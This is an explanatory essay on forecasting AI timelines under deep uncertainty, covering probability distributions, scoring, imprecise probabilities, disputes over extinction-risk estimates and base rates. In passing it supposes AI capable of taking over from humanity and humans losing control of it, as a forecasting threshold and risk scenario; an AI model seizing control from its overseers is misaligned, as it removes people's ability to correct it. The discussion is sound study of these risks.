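# Forecasting under deep uncertainty during rapid technological change

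## What forecasting a technological transformation involves

Forecasting a technological transformation means estimating when a new technology will reach certain abilities, how quickly people will adopt it and how much it will change the way they live. A forecaster also has to say how confident to be in each estimate, which is often harder. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the main current example. Researchers, companies and forecasting websites publish many estimates of when AI will reach certain abilities, and these differ by decades. Forecasters disagree about the odds, and some also disagree about which model of technology and the economy to use in calculating them. Planners call this condition deep uncertainty.

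A forecast that AI will "soon" be able to do most knowledge work, such as preparing accounts, contracts, code and reports, is a poor one because nothing could ever show it to be wrong. A specific date can be checked, but on its own it can hide how uncertain the forecaster is. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave 2032 as his date for AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does, but the philosopher Toby Ord notes in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that this was the middle of a wide range. Ord thinks most people who hear "in four years" take it to mean somewhere between three and five.

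### A range of dates instead of one

A fuller answer spreads the forecaster's belief over many dates. Each date gets a credence, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1 (or 0% and 100%). The credences add up to 1, and the whole set is a probability distribution. Here is an invented one, from an imaginary forecaster at the end of 2026:

| When AI can first do most knowledge work | Chance | Running total |
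|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 5% |
| 2028 | 15% | 20% |
| 2029 | 12% | 32% |
| 2030 | 10% | 42% |
| 2031 | 8% | 50% |
| 2032–2036 | 20% | 70% |
| 2037–2046 | 15% | 85% |
| 2047–2056 | 5% | 90% |
| After 2056, or never | 10% | 100% |

The mode, or most likely year, is 2028. The median is the end of 2031, by which time the event has a 50% chance of having happened. The 80% interval is the period that the forecaster thinks has an 80% chance of containing the true date. It runs from partway through 2028, when the cumulative probability passes 10%, to the end of 2056, when it reaches 90%.

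These numbers differ so much because the distribution is right-skewed. The event cannot come earlier than now, but it can come very late, so the late dates form a long thin tail. This tail makes the median later than the peak, and the top of the interval much later still. Somebody with these beliefs could say both that 2028 is the most likely year and that there is an 80% chance the event will not have happened by the end of 2028. An average date would not help, because the last row includes "never", which cannot be averaged.

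Real forecasts of AI have the same shape. In early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 of one way AI might develop, forecast when AI would be at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord suggests that a policymaker who understood this would sum it up as "no idea when". He thinks that summary understates what the forecast tells us but is still better than "four years". Planning around a single date also ignores most of the forecast. Kokotajlo thought the next US presidential term was the most likely one for the event, but gave it only a 35% chance, so preparing for that term alone would leave out nearly two-thirds of the probability.

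Confusing the mode with the median has already produced bad headlines. Around the start of 2026, several newspapers, including the *Guardian* and the *Independent*, reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his date. His group, the AI Futures Project, replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The newspapers had compared an old mode, 2027, with new medians. His median had in fact moved later, from 2028 (as of April 2025) to December 2030.

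### Keeping score

The imaginary forecaster in the table gave every possible date some chance, so one outcome can hardly prove such a forecast wrong. People can, however, check a long run of forecasts. Suppose a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of 100 days. If it rains on about 70 of them, she is well calibrated, meaning that her stated probabilities match the frequencies. If it rains on only 50, she was overconfident.

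The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain every day for 100 days, she scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 on each wet day and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 on each dry day. With 70 wet days and 30 dry ones, she averages 0.21. A bolder forecast of 90% every day would have averaged 0.25, as would a more cautious 50%, so her best policy is to state the probability she actually believes.

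Calibration alone is not enough. Suppose a colleague says 90% on half of those days and sees rain on 45 of the 50, then says 50% on the rest and sees rain on 25. He is as well calibrated as she is, but his average is 0.17 because he could tell the days that were nearly sure to be wet from those that were as likely to be dry as wet.

Forecasters can score a forecast about dates once they split it into yes-or-no questions with deadlines. The table gives a 20% chance of arrival by the end of 2028. That forecast scores 0.04 if the event hasn't happened by then and 0.64 if it has. It will be another thirty years before anyone can score the row that ends in 2056.

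Tournaments that keep score in this way have identified superforecasters, people whose forecasts have proved unusually accurate. Forecasters often start with a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the new one, and find the base rate, or how often the outcome occurred in that set. To predict whether a new railway will open on time, a forecaster would first find out what share of comparable railways did, and only then consider what is special about this one.

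### What the date refers to

"Most knowledge work" is still open to interpretation, and so are the terms that AI forecasters prefer. The most common is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that performs at human level across a wide range of work. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers can see the cloud clearly from below, but the mist thickens gradually as they climb, so they can't say exactly when they entered it.

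The wording of a question can affect a forecast more than the evidence does. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. For "full automation of labor", which sounds much the same, it was 2116. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) attribute the 69-year gap to framing. They expect the opposite bias on crowd forecasting websites. These sites need criteria that a judge can check, so their questions describe a narrower achievement that is easier to reach, and the forecast dates are probably too early.

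Transformative AI is defined by its effects, as AI capable enough to change civilisation dramatically, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. Forecasters use different thresholds. Ord would also count AI that could take over from humanity if its aims were bad, or AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable. Holden Karnofsky's 2016 definition of the term required a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, and later modellers have often looked for economic growth ten times as fast. Ord's median date for AI that could take over the world and is doubling the rate of progress is 2038, with an 80% interval from three years to a hundred. Someone who shared all his beliefs but used the tenfold growth threshold could give a later date.

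Sarma and colleagues distinguish three events that a forecast date might refer to. The first is that a capability exists, perhaps only inside the company that built it. The second is that people use it widely in products and at work. The third is that it changes society enough to affect productivity, jobs or the balance of power between states. The gaps between these events can be long. American factories adopted electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. The gap between the first two can also be short. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, reached 100 million users within two months of its release. Sufficiently able AI might shorten the gaps further by helping with its own adoption. Because the events can be years apart, an engineer who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

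Some disagreements over AI dates shrink once it is clear that the forecasts are about different events, though they rarely disappear. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) put his median for the full automation of remote work about 20 years away, some fifteen years after Kokotajlo's date for expert-level AI. Part of that gap may come from the choice of target, because work gets automated only when employers reorganise it around the machines. But the two men also disagree about when AI will be capable of the work. In 2023 both answered the same question, about when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, and their medians were far apart.

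### Why rapid change is harder to forecast

Forecasters estimate base rates from past cases, but a technology that might transform the world in a few years has few close precedents. Steam and electricity transformed economies, but neither could research how to improve itself. Sarma and colleagues regard AGI as unprecedented and think historical analogies are of limited value for it.

Feedback is also slow. A weather forecaster can check tomorrow's forecast within a day, but someone forecasting 2045 must wait nearly twenty years, and accuracy on short-range questions may not carry over to long-range ones. Forecasting nearer events brings feedback sooner. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete by the end of the year, giving a median and a range from the 20th to the 80th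 percentile. Within two months, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged her software forecasts much too conservative. Such feedback depends on tests that can still measure what AI can do, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

Some causes of progress, most obviously AI that helps researchers build better AI, speed up as they operate. Suppose that a milestone is ten years of work away at today's pace. If the pace stays steady, the wait is ten years. If the pace rises by 10% a year, the wait is a little over seven years, and if it rises by 50% a year, under four and a half. But if each year brings 10% less progress than the year before, because the easy discoveries came first, AI approaches the milestone without ever reaching it. Modest disagreements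 about the strength of the feedback loop therefore produce very large disagreements about the date. A slowdown also delays the milestone by far more than an equal speed-up brings it forward, which is one reason the distribution of possible dates has a long right-hand tail.

The feedback loop in which AI helps develop AI is already operating to some degree. Anthropic estimates that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. The Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) gives these figures, which are based on ratings by other Claude models.

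In November, METR published an outside assessment of the same company, which a small team had examined for eleven weeks between August and October. The team found, as Lorica (2026) summarises in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for some 80% of the current acceleration. The twofold figure is rough, since other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. In METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the team found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace the reasoning.

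The finding surprised even people who expected fast progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who work with Kokotajlo at the AI Futures Project, interpret METR's figures to mean that AI has multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. If METR is right, that forecast has a Brier score above 0.92, where 1 is the worst possible. A single miss is weak evidence of poor calibration, since events with a 4% chance happen one time in twenty-five, but the group concluded that its model was wrong. Its members now give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, provided nobody deliberately slows development down. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026)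 writes that if the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. The arithmetic above does not settle whether it compounds.

People and institutions do not speed up along with the research. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the technology and politics of 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. In that scenario, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. They also give a real case from 2020, when the US drug regulator held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because its rules require at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings.

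## Deep uncertainty and whether probabilities still mean anything

People who disagree about when AI will do most knowledge work can at least compare dates. When they turn to what it will do to wages, governments or war, they often cannot agree on what to calculate. The research organisation RAND has a definition for such cases. In RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, uncertainty is deep when experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of these:

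- the model, meaning how the main forces in a system affect one another
- the probabilities to give to the important variables
- the values, meaning how to weigh one desirable outcome against another

The definition covers disagreement as well as ignorance. Two economists may each be sure of their own model of how AI affects wages, but a minister who has to choose between the models still faces deep uncertainty.

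A fair die meets none of the conditions for deep uncertainty. Everybody accepts the same model of it, each face has a one-in-six chance, and the players know what they stand to win.

Next year's election is a less clear case. Pollsters disagree about turnout, but they can base their numbers on polls and earlier elections, and the result will soon show how good those numbers were. Voters also disagree about values, since supporters of rival parties want opposite results. RAND's definition requires only one of its conditions to hold, so read literally, it counts almost any election as deeply uncertain. That seems right for an official who must plan on behalf of the whole country, but it makes no difference to someone who only wants to forecast the winner.

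The social effects of advanced AI meet all three conditions. Some economists model AI as a tool that spreads over decades, as electricity did, and others as a new workforce of researchers that speeds up its own improvement. Forecasters' median dates for advanced AI are more than a decade apart. People who agreed on the model and the dates would still have to decide how much unemployment to accept in exchange for faster medical progress.

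The systems engineer Jan Kwakkel writes in *Managing deep uncertainty* that people facing deep uncertainty can list plausible futures but cannot rank them by likelihood or importance. One reader objected that this is a matter of degree, because anyone who can list scenarios usually has some reason to think one more likely than another. Kwakkel agreed that there is a spectrum, and that many problems mix deeply uncertain factors with ones that ordinary risk analysis can handle. AI is one such problem, since an engineer can estimate how much electricity a new data centre will use next year even if nobody can say how AI will affect democracy.

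### Risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), reserved the word "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. He sorted probabilities by where they come from. A gambler can work out the chances of a die roll from general principles. An insurer cannot do this for house fires, but can count the fires among thousands of similar houses. A manufacturer considering whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, because too few cases resemble this one. He makes an estimate, then judges how far to trust it. Knight thought the manufacturer's decision depends as much on that trust as on the estimate.

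An insurer that covers enough houses can treat fires as a predictable yearly cost, but a manufacturer has only one factory to enlarge. Knight admitted that the distinction is not sharp, since nothing is wholly unique and somebody could always compile statistics on factory extensions, though he found it hard to imagine anyone acting on them.

Knight's uncertainty is narrower than RAND's because it concerns only the probabilities. His manufacturer may understand the market and know that he wants profit without knowing the odds. Ambiguity, as the economist Daniel Ellsberg defined it in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), depends on the amount, type, reliability and consistency of a person's information about the odds. More information doesn't always reduce ambiguity, since new evidence may conflict with the old. One of Ellsberg's examples was the outcome of research and development.

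Deep uncertainty also differs from plain ignorance of a fact that someone could look up, such as the population of Peru. Nobody can look up the effect of AI on wages in 2045, which depends partly on what people decide to do before then.

### The argument that everyone has a credence

Many philosophers and statisticians think that a rational person has a usable credence in any claim, however poor the evidence. The philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested in the 1920s that we can measure a belief by the bets it leads to. A credence of one-third, for instance, is the sort of belief that would lead someone to bet at odds of 2 to 1. The statistician Leonard Savage turned this idea into a set of axioms in 1954. In outline, the argument has these premises:

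1. People cannot avoid choosing. A government that puts off a decision about AI has chosen to leave things as they are for now.
2. A rational person can compare any two options, and her preferences are consistent. If she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.
3. If two options pay the same in some circumstance, the size of that payment should not affect her choice between them. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.
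4. Which of two events she would rather bet on does not depend on the size of the prize.
5. She never picks an option that is worse than another in some circumstances and better in none.

Her choices between bets therefore rank events by likelihood, in a way that obeys the laws of probability. A few more technical axioms let us turn this ranking into numbers. To find her credence that AI will reach some milestone by 2030, we could offer her a choice between $100 if it does and $100 if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. We vary the number of red balls until she does not mind which bet she gets. If that happens at 37 red balls, her credence is 37%.

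The argument works well against the claim that nobody can know anything about a single event. The economist G. L. S. Shackle imagined two cricket captains who throw a die to settle who bats first. Australia bats first if it shows a one, and England if it shows anything else. Shackle thought the only answer to "Who will bat first?" was that we do not know. Ellsberg replied that most of us would happily bet on England, and that people will also bet on events for which they have no statistics.

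The second premise is more doubtful than it looks. The philosopher Mark Kaplan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), distinguishes being indifferent from being undecided. Suppose a woman has no preference between a job in Lagos and a job in Oslo. An extra $100 a year in Oslo will settle the matter if she is indifferent, but probably won't if she is undecided. She will eventually have to take one job, but her choice won't show that she had an exact rate of exchange between them all along. Bets on poorly understood events may be similar, and it isn't obvious that being undecided is irrational.

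### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg challenged the third premise. He described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, in a proportion the player does not know. The player bets on the color of one ball drawn at random, choosing first between red and black, and then between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow".

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
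| Red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| Black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People very often choose red from the first pair and "black or yellow" from the second. These bets are attractive because their odds are known. Red wins with exactly 30 of the 90 balls, and "black or yellow" with exactly 60. A bet on black could have anywhere from 0 to 60 winning balls, and a bet on "red or yellow" anywhere from 30 to 90.

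But no set of probabilities fits both choices. If the player's probabilities for red, black and yellow are r, b and y, then preferring red to black because it seems likelier to win implies r > b. Preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" for the same reason implies b + y > r + y, and therefore b > r, which contradicts the first choice. A dislike of risk cannot explain this, because every bet pays either $100 or nothing and only the chance of winning differs. Some people make the opposite choice both times, which leads to the same contradiction.

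The player has broken the sure-thing principle. If the ball is yellow, both bets in the first pair pay nothing and both bets in the second pay $100. According to the principle, she should ignore the yellow column, and without it the two pairs are identical.

Ellsberg put his questions to some of the leading decision theorists of the time and let them reconsider their answers in light of the axioms. A few, such as Paul Samuelson, kept to the axioms. Others, including Savage himself, wanted to keep the choices that violated them. The survey was informal, and these choices might still be mistakes, since clever people can persist in an error. But it is hard to attribute Savage's answer to a misunderstanding of his own theory.

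Many later experiments found the same pattern, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites others in which it was rarer. It also describes an explanation from Al-Najjar and Weinstein that doesn't rely on ambiguity. In ordinary life, somebody who offers you a bet probably knows something you don't. A player who brings this suspicion into the laboratory may avoid bets that the experimenter could have rigged, even if she assigns a precise probability to the rigging.

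### Ranges of probabilities

If we take the choices at face value, one way to explain them is to give the player a range of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares her state of mind to a committee whose members each have precise probabilities but disagree about black and yellow. They all give red one-third. Their probabilities for black cover the whole range from zero to two-thirds, and each member's probabilities for black and yellow add up to two-thirds.

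She then needs a rule for turning the committee's views into a choice. A cautious rule is to value each bet at the lowest amount any member thinks it is worth. All the members value the bet on red at about $33, but the member who thinks there are no black balls values the bet on black at nothing. The lowest value for "red or yellow" is about $33, while every member values "black or yellow" at about $67. So she picks red over black and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", as most of Ellsberg's respondents did.

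The main argument for ranges is that they show how much evidence supports a belief. A forecaster might give 50% both to heads on a coin she has tossed ten thousand times and to a claim about AI she has barely thought about. The single number doesn't show this difference. It can also be implausibly exact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the chance that the world will have warmed by more than four degrees by 2080. If 75% seems reasonable, it is hard to say what is wrong with 75.001%. The encyclopedia's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* records that the economist John Maynard Keynes had already denied in 1921 that every probability has a numerical value.

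In *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, the philosopher Adam Elga starts with a case where a range of probabilities seems natural. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It seems silly to insist that you should be 54% confident that the next object will be toothpaste, rather than 18% or 91%.

Elga nevertheless thinks that ranges lead to bad decisions. Suppose someone gives a claim a probability range of 30% to 70% and is offered two bets on it, one after the other. Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Anyone who accepts both bets will gain $5 whether or not the claim is true.

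A person with a precise credence p expects to make 15 − 25p dollars from bet A, which is a gain if p is below 60%, and 25p − 10 dollars from bet B, which is a gain if p is above 40%. At least one of the bets is therefore worth taking, whatever the value of p. But a person with the range who applies the cautious rule to each bet separately turns both down, because bet A loses $2.50 on average if the probability is 70% and bet B loses $2.50 on average if it is 30%. She misses the certain $5 she would have made by taking both.

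She can avoid this by planning ahead if she knows that both bets are coming. The problem Elga raises occurs once she has refused bet A, because only bet B is left, and taken alone it still looks bad to part of her committee. How serious this is depends on how much we expect of a rational person. Missing a sure gain across two separate decisions seems to me less serious than accepting a sure loss in one.

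The drawbacks of using a range of probabilities or a single number are easiest to compare in a policy decision. Suppose a law costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a disaster that would do $100 billion of damage. The law is worth passing if the chance of the disaster is above 1%. A minister whose range runs from 0.1% to 10% gets no answer without a further rule, and under the cautious rule the most worried member of the committee in effect decides. A minister who settles on 2% gets a clear answer and passes the law. But 0.5% would have led to the opposite decision, and the evidence may not favour one figure over the other. The choice between a range and a number would not matter if the whole range lay above 1%, or below it.

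### Why total ignorance does not mean 50%

Someone who wants a precise number but has no evidence might use the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when you know of no reason to favour one over another. For a yes-or-no question, that means 50%. This 50% rule came up in a 2023 dispute about AI between the blogger Scott Alexander and the economist Tyler Cowen.

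Giving every outcome the same probability produces different answers depending on how you divide up the possibilities. Suppose a forecaster knows nothing about how advanced AI will affect unemployment. If she lists two outcomes, that unemployment rises or that it does not, a rise gets 50%. If she lists three, that it rises, falls or stays about the same, a rise gets 33%, even though she has learned nothing new.

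This could cost her money. She would buy a ticket that pays $100 if unemployment rises for $49 when given the two-way list, then sell it for $34 when given the three-way list. A dealer could make $15 by changing the wording, without knowing any more about AI than she does.

Dividing the outcomes more finely does not help, and she could go on dividing them forever. If she splits "rises" into "rises a little" and "rises a lot", she has four outcomes, and the chance of a rise goes back up to 50%.

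The principle of indifference works when the possible outcomes are really symmetric. Knight observed that we know there is no reason for a coin to land heads rather than tails, which is more than failing to think of one. The forum post *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* discusses Elga's example of whether the number of people born in 1984 was even. Evidence is scarce, but symmetry makes about 50% a sensible answer. There is no comparable symmetry between a rise in unemployment and a fall.

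### Estimates of the risk of extinction

The best-known attack on the use of probabilities in AI policy is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024). They accept that people can give probabilities to unique events, but argue that a government should not impose burdensome restrictions, such as limits on releasing open AI models, based on a probability it cannot justify to the people affected. They consider three ways a forecaster might justify one.

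Inductive estimates rely on a reference class of past cases. A car insurer can look at accidents among similar drivers, and its estimate might vary by about 20% depending on the data it picks. For human extinction from AI, forecasters have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor think that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. The blogger titotal makes a similar point in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. A trend line through the deaths that AI has caused so far would probably imply a tiny risk of extinction, but it would describe present systems, not the future ones that people fear.

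Deductive estimates rely on a theory. In one story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a thief at exactly two-thirds because he has worked out that the thief is searching six plaster busts for a hidden jewel. Real cases are rarely this simple, though asteroid impacts come close. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, and they can use physics to estimate roughly how big an impact would have to be to ruin world agriculture. For AI, some modellers assume that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a human brain, but they have to guess how much that is. Even a correct guess would not show whether people would lose control of AI, and no model can give the probability that it is itself wrong.

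That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as guesses. Their main evidence is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, with cash rewards for success, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the chart.

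Many of the participants must be badly wrong, because their estimates are so far apart, but that does not mean the risk is small. Even the superforecasters' median is about one in 260, which most governments would take seriously for any other cause of extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record cannot tell us whom to believe about very rare events. They imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of everything, and a rival who knows it too but never goes below 1%, even for events whose real chance is one in a million. On average, this worsens her Brier score by only about 0.0001 for each such event, and events with a probability below 1% make up a hundredth of the questions. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell reliably from Brier scores that she is the worse forecaster.

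This overstates the problem. The trillion comes from comparing average scores over questions of every kind, and a direct check of calibration is far more sensitive. If the rival gives 1% to each of a thousand separate events whose real probability is one in a million, she should expect about ten to happen, and almost certainly none will. This check can catch a forecaster who habitually exaggerates rare risks, provided there are enough rare risks to ask about. Nobody can check a thousand arrivals of superintelligent AI. The stronger objection is the one about induction, that skill at forecasting other things may not carry over.

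Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They set aside possible biases in the other direction because, they argue, the burden of proof lies with those who want restrictions. But that principle is about when a state may limit freedom, and it doesn't help estimate the risk.

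### The replies

Some critics thought the two had misunderstood probability. The show notes to Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy*, a podcast episode from August 2024, say they got the basics of Bayesian reasoning wrong. This criticism mostly doesn't apply, since the two had already granted that unique events can have probabilities.

Molly Hickman's *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) gives a more careful reply. Hickman worked for Metaculus, a forecasting website, so she had a stake in the question. She argues that people who refuse to give numbers still rely on a model of what will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and that good policies suit a range of possible estimates. Hickman asks how much the risk would increase and what range of estimates they mean.

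She is right that a refusal can still imply a probability. A minister who rejects the $1 billion law because it costs more than it is worth has treated the chance of the disaster as less than 1%, even if he never says so. But that upper limit is all we can infer from his decision. If he instead rejected the law because he thinks a state has no right to restrict people based on a contested belief, we can't infer even that. Narayanan and Kapoor rely largely on this second kind of reason.

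Hickman also argues that words are worse than numbers for expressing likelihood. In one test, 23 NATO officers interpreted phrases about likelihood in widely different ways. As a counterexample, Narayanan and Kapoor cite Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15%, a figure that bewildered experts. Stating a number makes the speaker's estimate clear, but listeners may still disagree about whether it is large.

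Numbers also let readers spot contradictions that a phrase like "very unlikely" would hide. Hickman unintentionally provides an example. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at about one in a million, but would raise that to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance. These figures cannot all be right, because a 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand risk after it already comes to one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's total.

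Her best real example is the Russian invasion of Ukraine. While newspapers and officials disagreed about whether it would happen, the Metaculus crowd gave it 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% on January 28 and 70% on February 11. Russia invaded on February 24. Those forecasts were more useful than the conflicting articles, though one success is weak evidence of calibration. The invasion was also much easier to forecast than extinction, since Russia had attacked its neighbours before and the question was resolved within weeks.

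The two sides disagree less about near-term events. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, as long as the question measures something that matters, and they accept a record of success as evidence for such forecasts. In 2024 Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it meant little, because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams. They reject Hickman's proposal to use the same short-range record to decide whose picture of AI to trust on the larger questions.

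One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse. The essay recommends policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader suggested that they should also help if it is high. Planners who look for robust strategies, which do acceptably well across many plausible futures, would test a policy against both cases.

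The other reader asked what forecasters assume about human action when they estimate extinction risk. Astronomers can work out the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth if nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such baseline, because people build it, and companies try to make it controllable as part of making a product that sells. A forecast of 3% might already account for the safety laws that a government is using it to decide on. To choose a law, the government needs two conditional forecasts, one of the risk with the law and one without it, and a single figure for extinction by 2100 provides neither.

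## Base rates, historical comparisons and trends

Someone who has to forecast AI without an agreed model of it can start from how similar past cases turned out. In the 1970s, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was on a team in Israel writing a school textbook on decision-making. The members guessed that they needed about two more years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done from the same stage. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years. The expert had also guessed two years, although he already knew these figures. The team took another eight years to finish the book.

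The team's guess came from the inside view, which means reasoning from details of the particular case, such as how many chapters remain and how fast the team writes. The expert's figures gave the outside view, which means starting from what happened in similar cases. The inside view tends to leave out delays nobody has thought of, while the outside view leaves out whatever makes this case different. The outside view is easy to take for a textbook because everyone agrees on what counts as a similar case.

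### Which past cases resemble AI

One reference class for advanced AI is major inventions, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer. They took decades to spread, and they destroyed some jobs and created others. No invention has yet wiped out humanity or taken control from it, so this class suggests that AI will change a great deal but leave us in control.

Another historical comparison is the spread of a more capable species into the territory of less capable ones. Neanderthals disappeared within several thousand years of modern humans' arrival in Europe. Most of the large land animals of Australia and the Americas died out after people reached those continents, though a changing climate probably played a part. Chimpanzees survive largely where people leave them enough forest. On this record, creating something more capable than ourselves looks like a very bad idea.

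Advanced AI would belong to both classes, since people would make it and it might be more capable than they are. To choose between the classes, a forecaster has to say which feature of each produced its outcomes. Inventions may have stayed under control because none of them could make plans. Species may displace one another because natural selection made them compete for food and land, a drive AI developers need not copy. These are claims about mechanisms, so forecasters need the inside view to choose which outside view to use.

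Averaging the two classes doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a forecaster estimates the risk of losing control as zero based on inventions and 70% based on species. Her average is 35% if she weights the classes equally, but 3.5% if she gives the species class a weight of 5%. She can't determine the right weight from the historical record. Base rates are more useful for narrower questions, such as how late a new data centre will open, because there are many past cases and people agree on which ones count.

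### Counting years of failure

A forecaster can also ask how long people have tried to do something without success. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for this in the eighteenth century. Suppose that each year has the same unknown chance p of success, and that before anyone tries, every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. A given p would produce n failures in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so a long run of failures makes the high values implausible. The chance of success next year is the average of p, with each value weighted by how well it predicted the failures:

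∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/[(n + 1)(n + 2)] ÷ 1/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 2)

Historians usually date the field of AI to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. If nobody has built AGI in the 70 years since, the chance of success next year under Laplace's rule of succession is 1/72, or 1.4%. After n years without success, the rule gives a chance of m/(n + m + 1) that success comes within the next m years. For the next ten years, that is 10/81, or about 12%.

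That answer depends heavily on the start date. If we count from Homer's description of golden serving-women with minds of their own, some 2,700 years ago, the chance for the next ten years falls to 0.4%. If serious attempts began only in 2012, when the current methods of training neural networks came into wide use, it rises to 40%.

Laplace's rule also gives implausible answers early on. In 1956, with no failures yet, it would have put the chance of success in the first year at 50%. Counting that year as twelve monthly attempts instead of one would have raised the chance to 92%. The principle of indifference likewise gives different answers depending on how people divide up the possibilities.

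Tom Davidson, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to repair the rule in a 2021 report on what he called semi-informative priors. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky explains the report's question using a hypothetical person who went into isolation on the day that people began investing in AI. Once a year she hears how long they have been trying, how much they have invested and whether they have succeeded. The question is what she should expect from that information alone.

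She can start with much lower odds than Laplace did. If she gives the first year a 1 in 300 chance of success, the next year's chance after n failures is 1/(300 + n). After 70 failures, the chance for the next ten years is 2.6% instead of 12%. She can also define a trial as a unit of researchers' working time or of the computation they used, instead of a calendar year, as Davidson considered. This matters because both have grown so quickly. If research effort doubles every ten years, the next ten years will contain about as much of it as all of history so far. Laplace's original rule, applied to units of effort, would put the chance of success in those ten years at nearly 50%.

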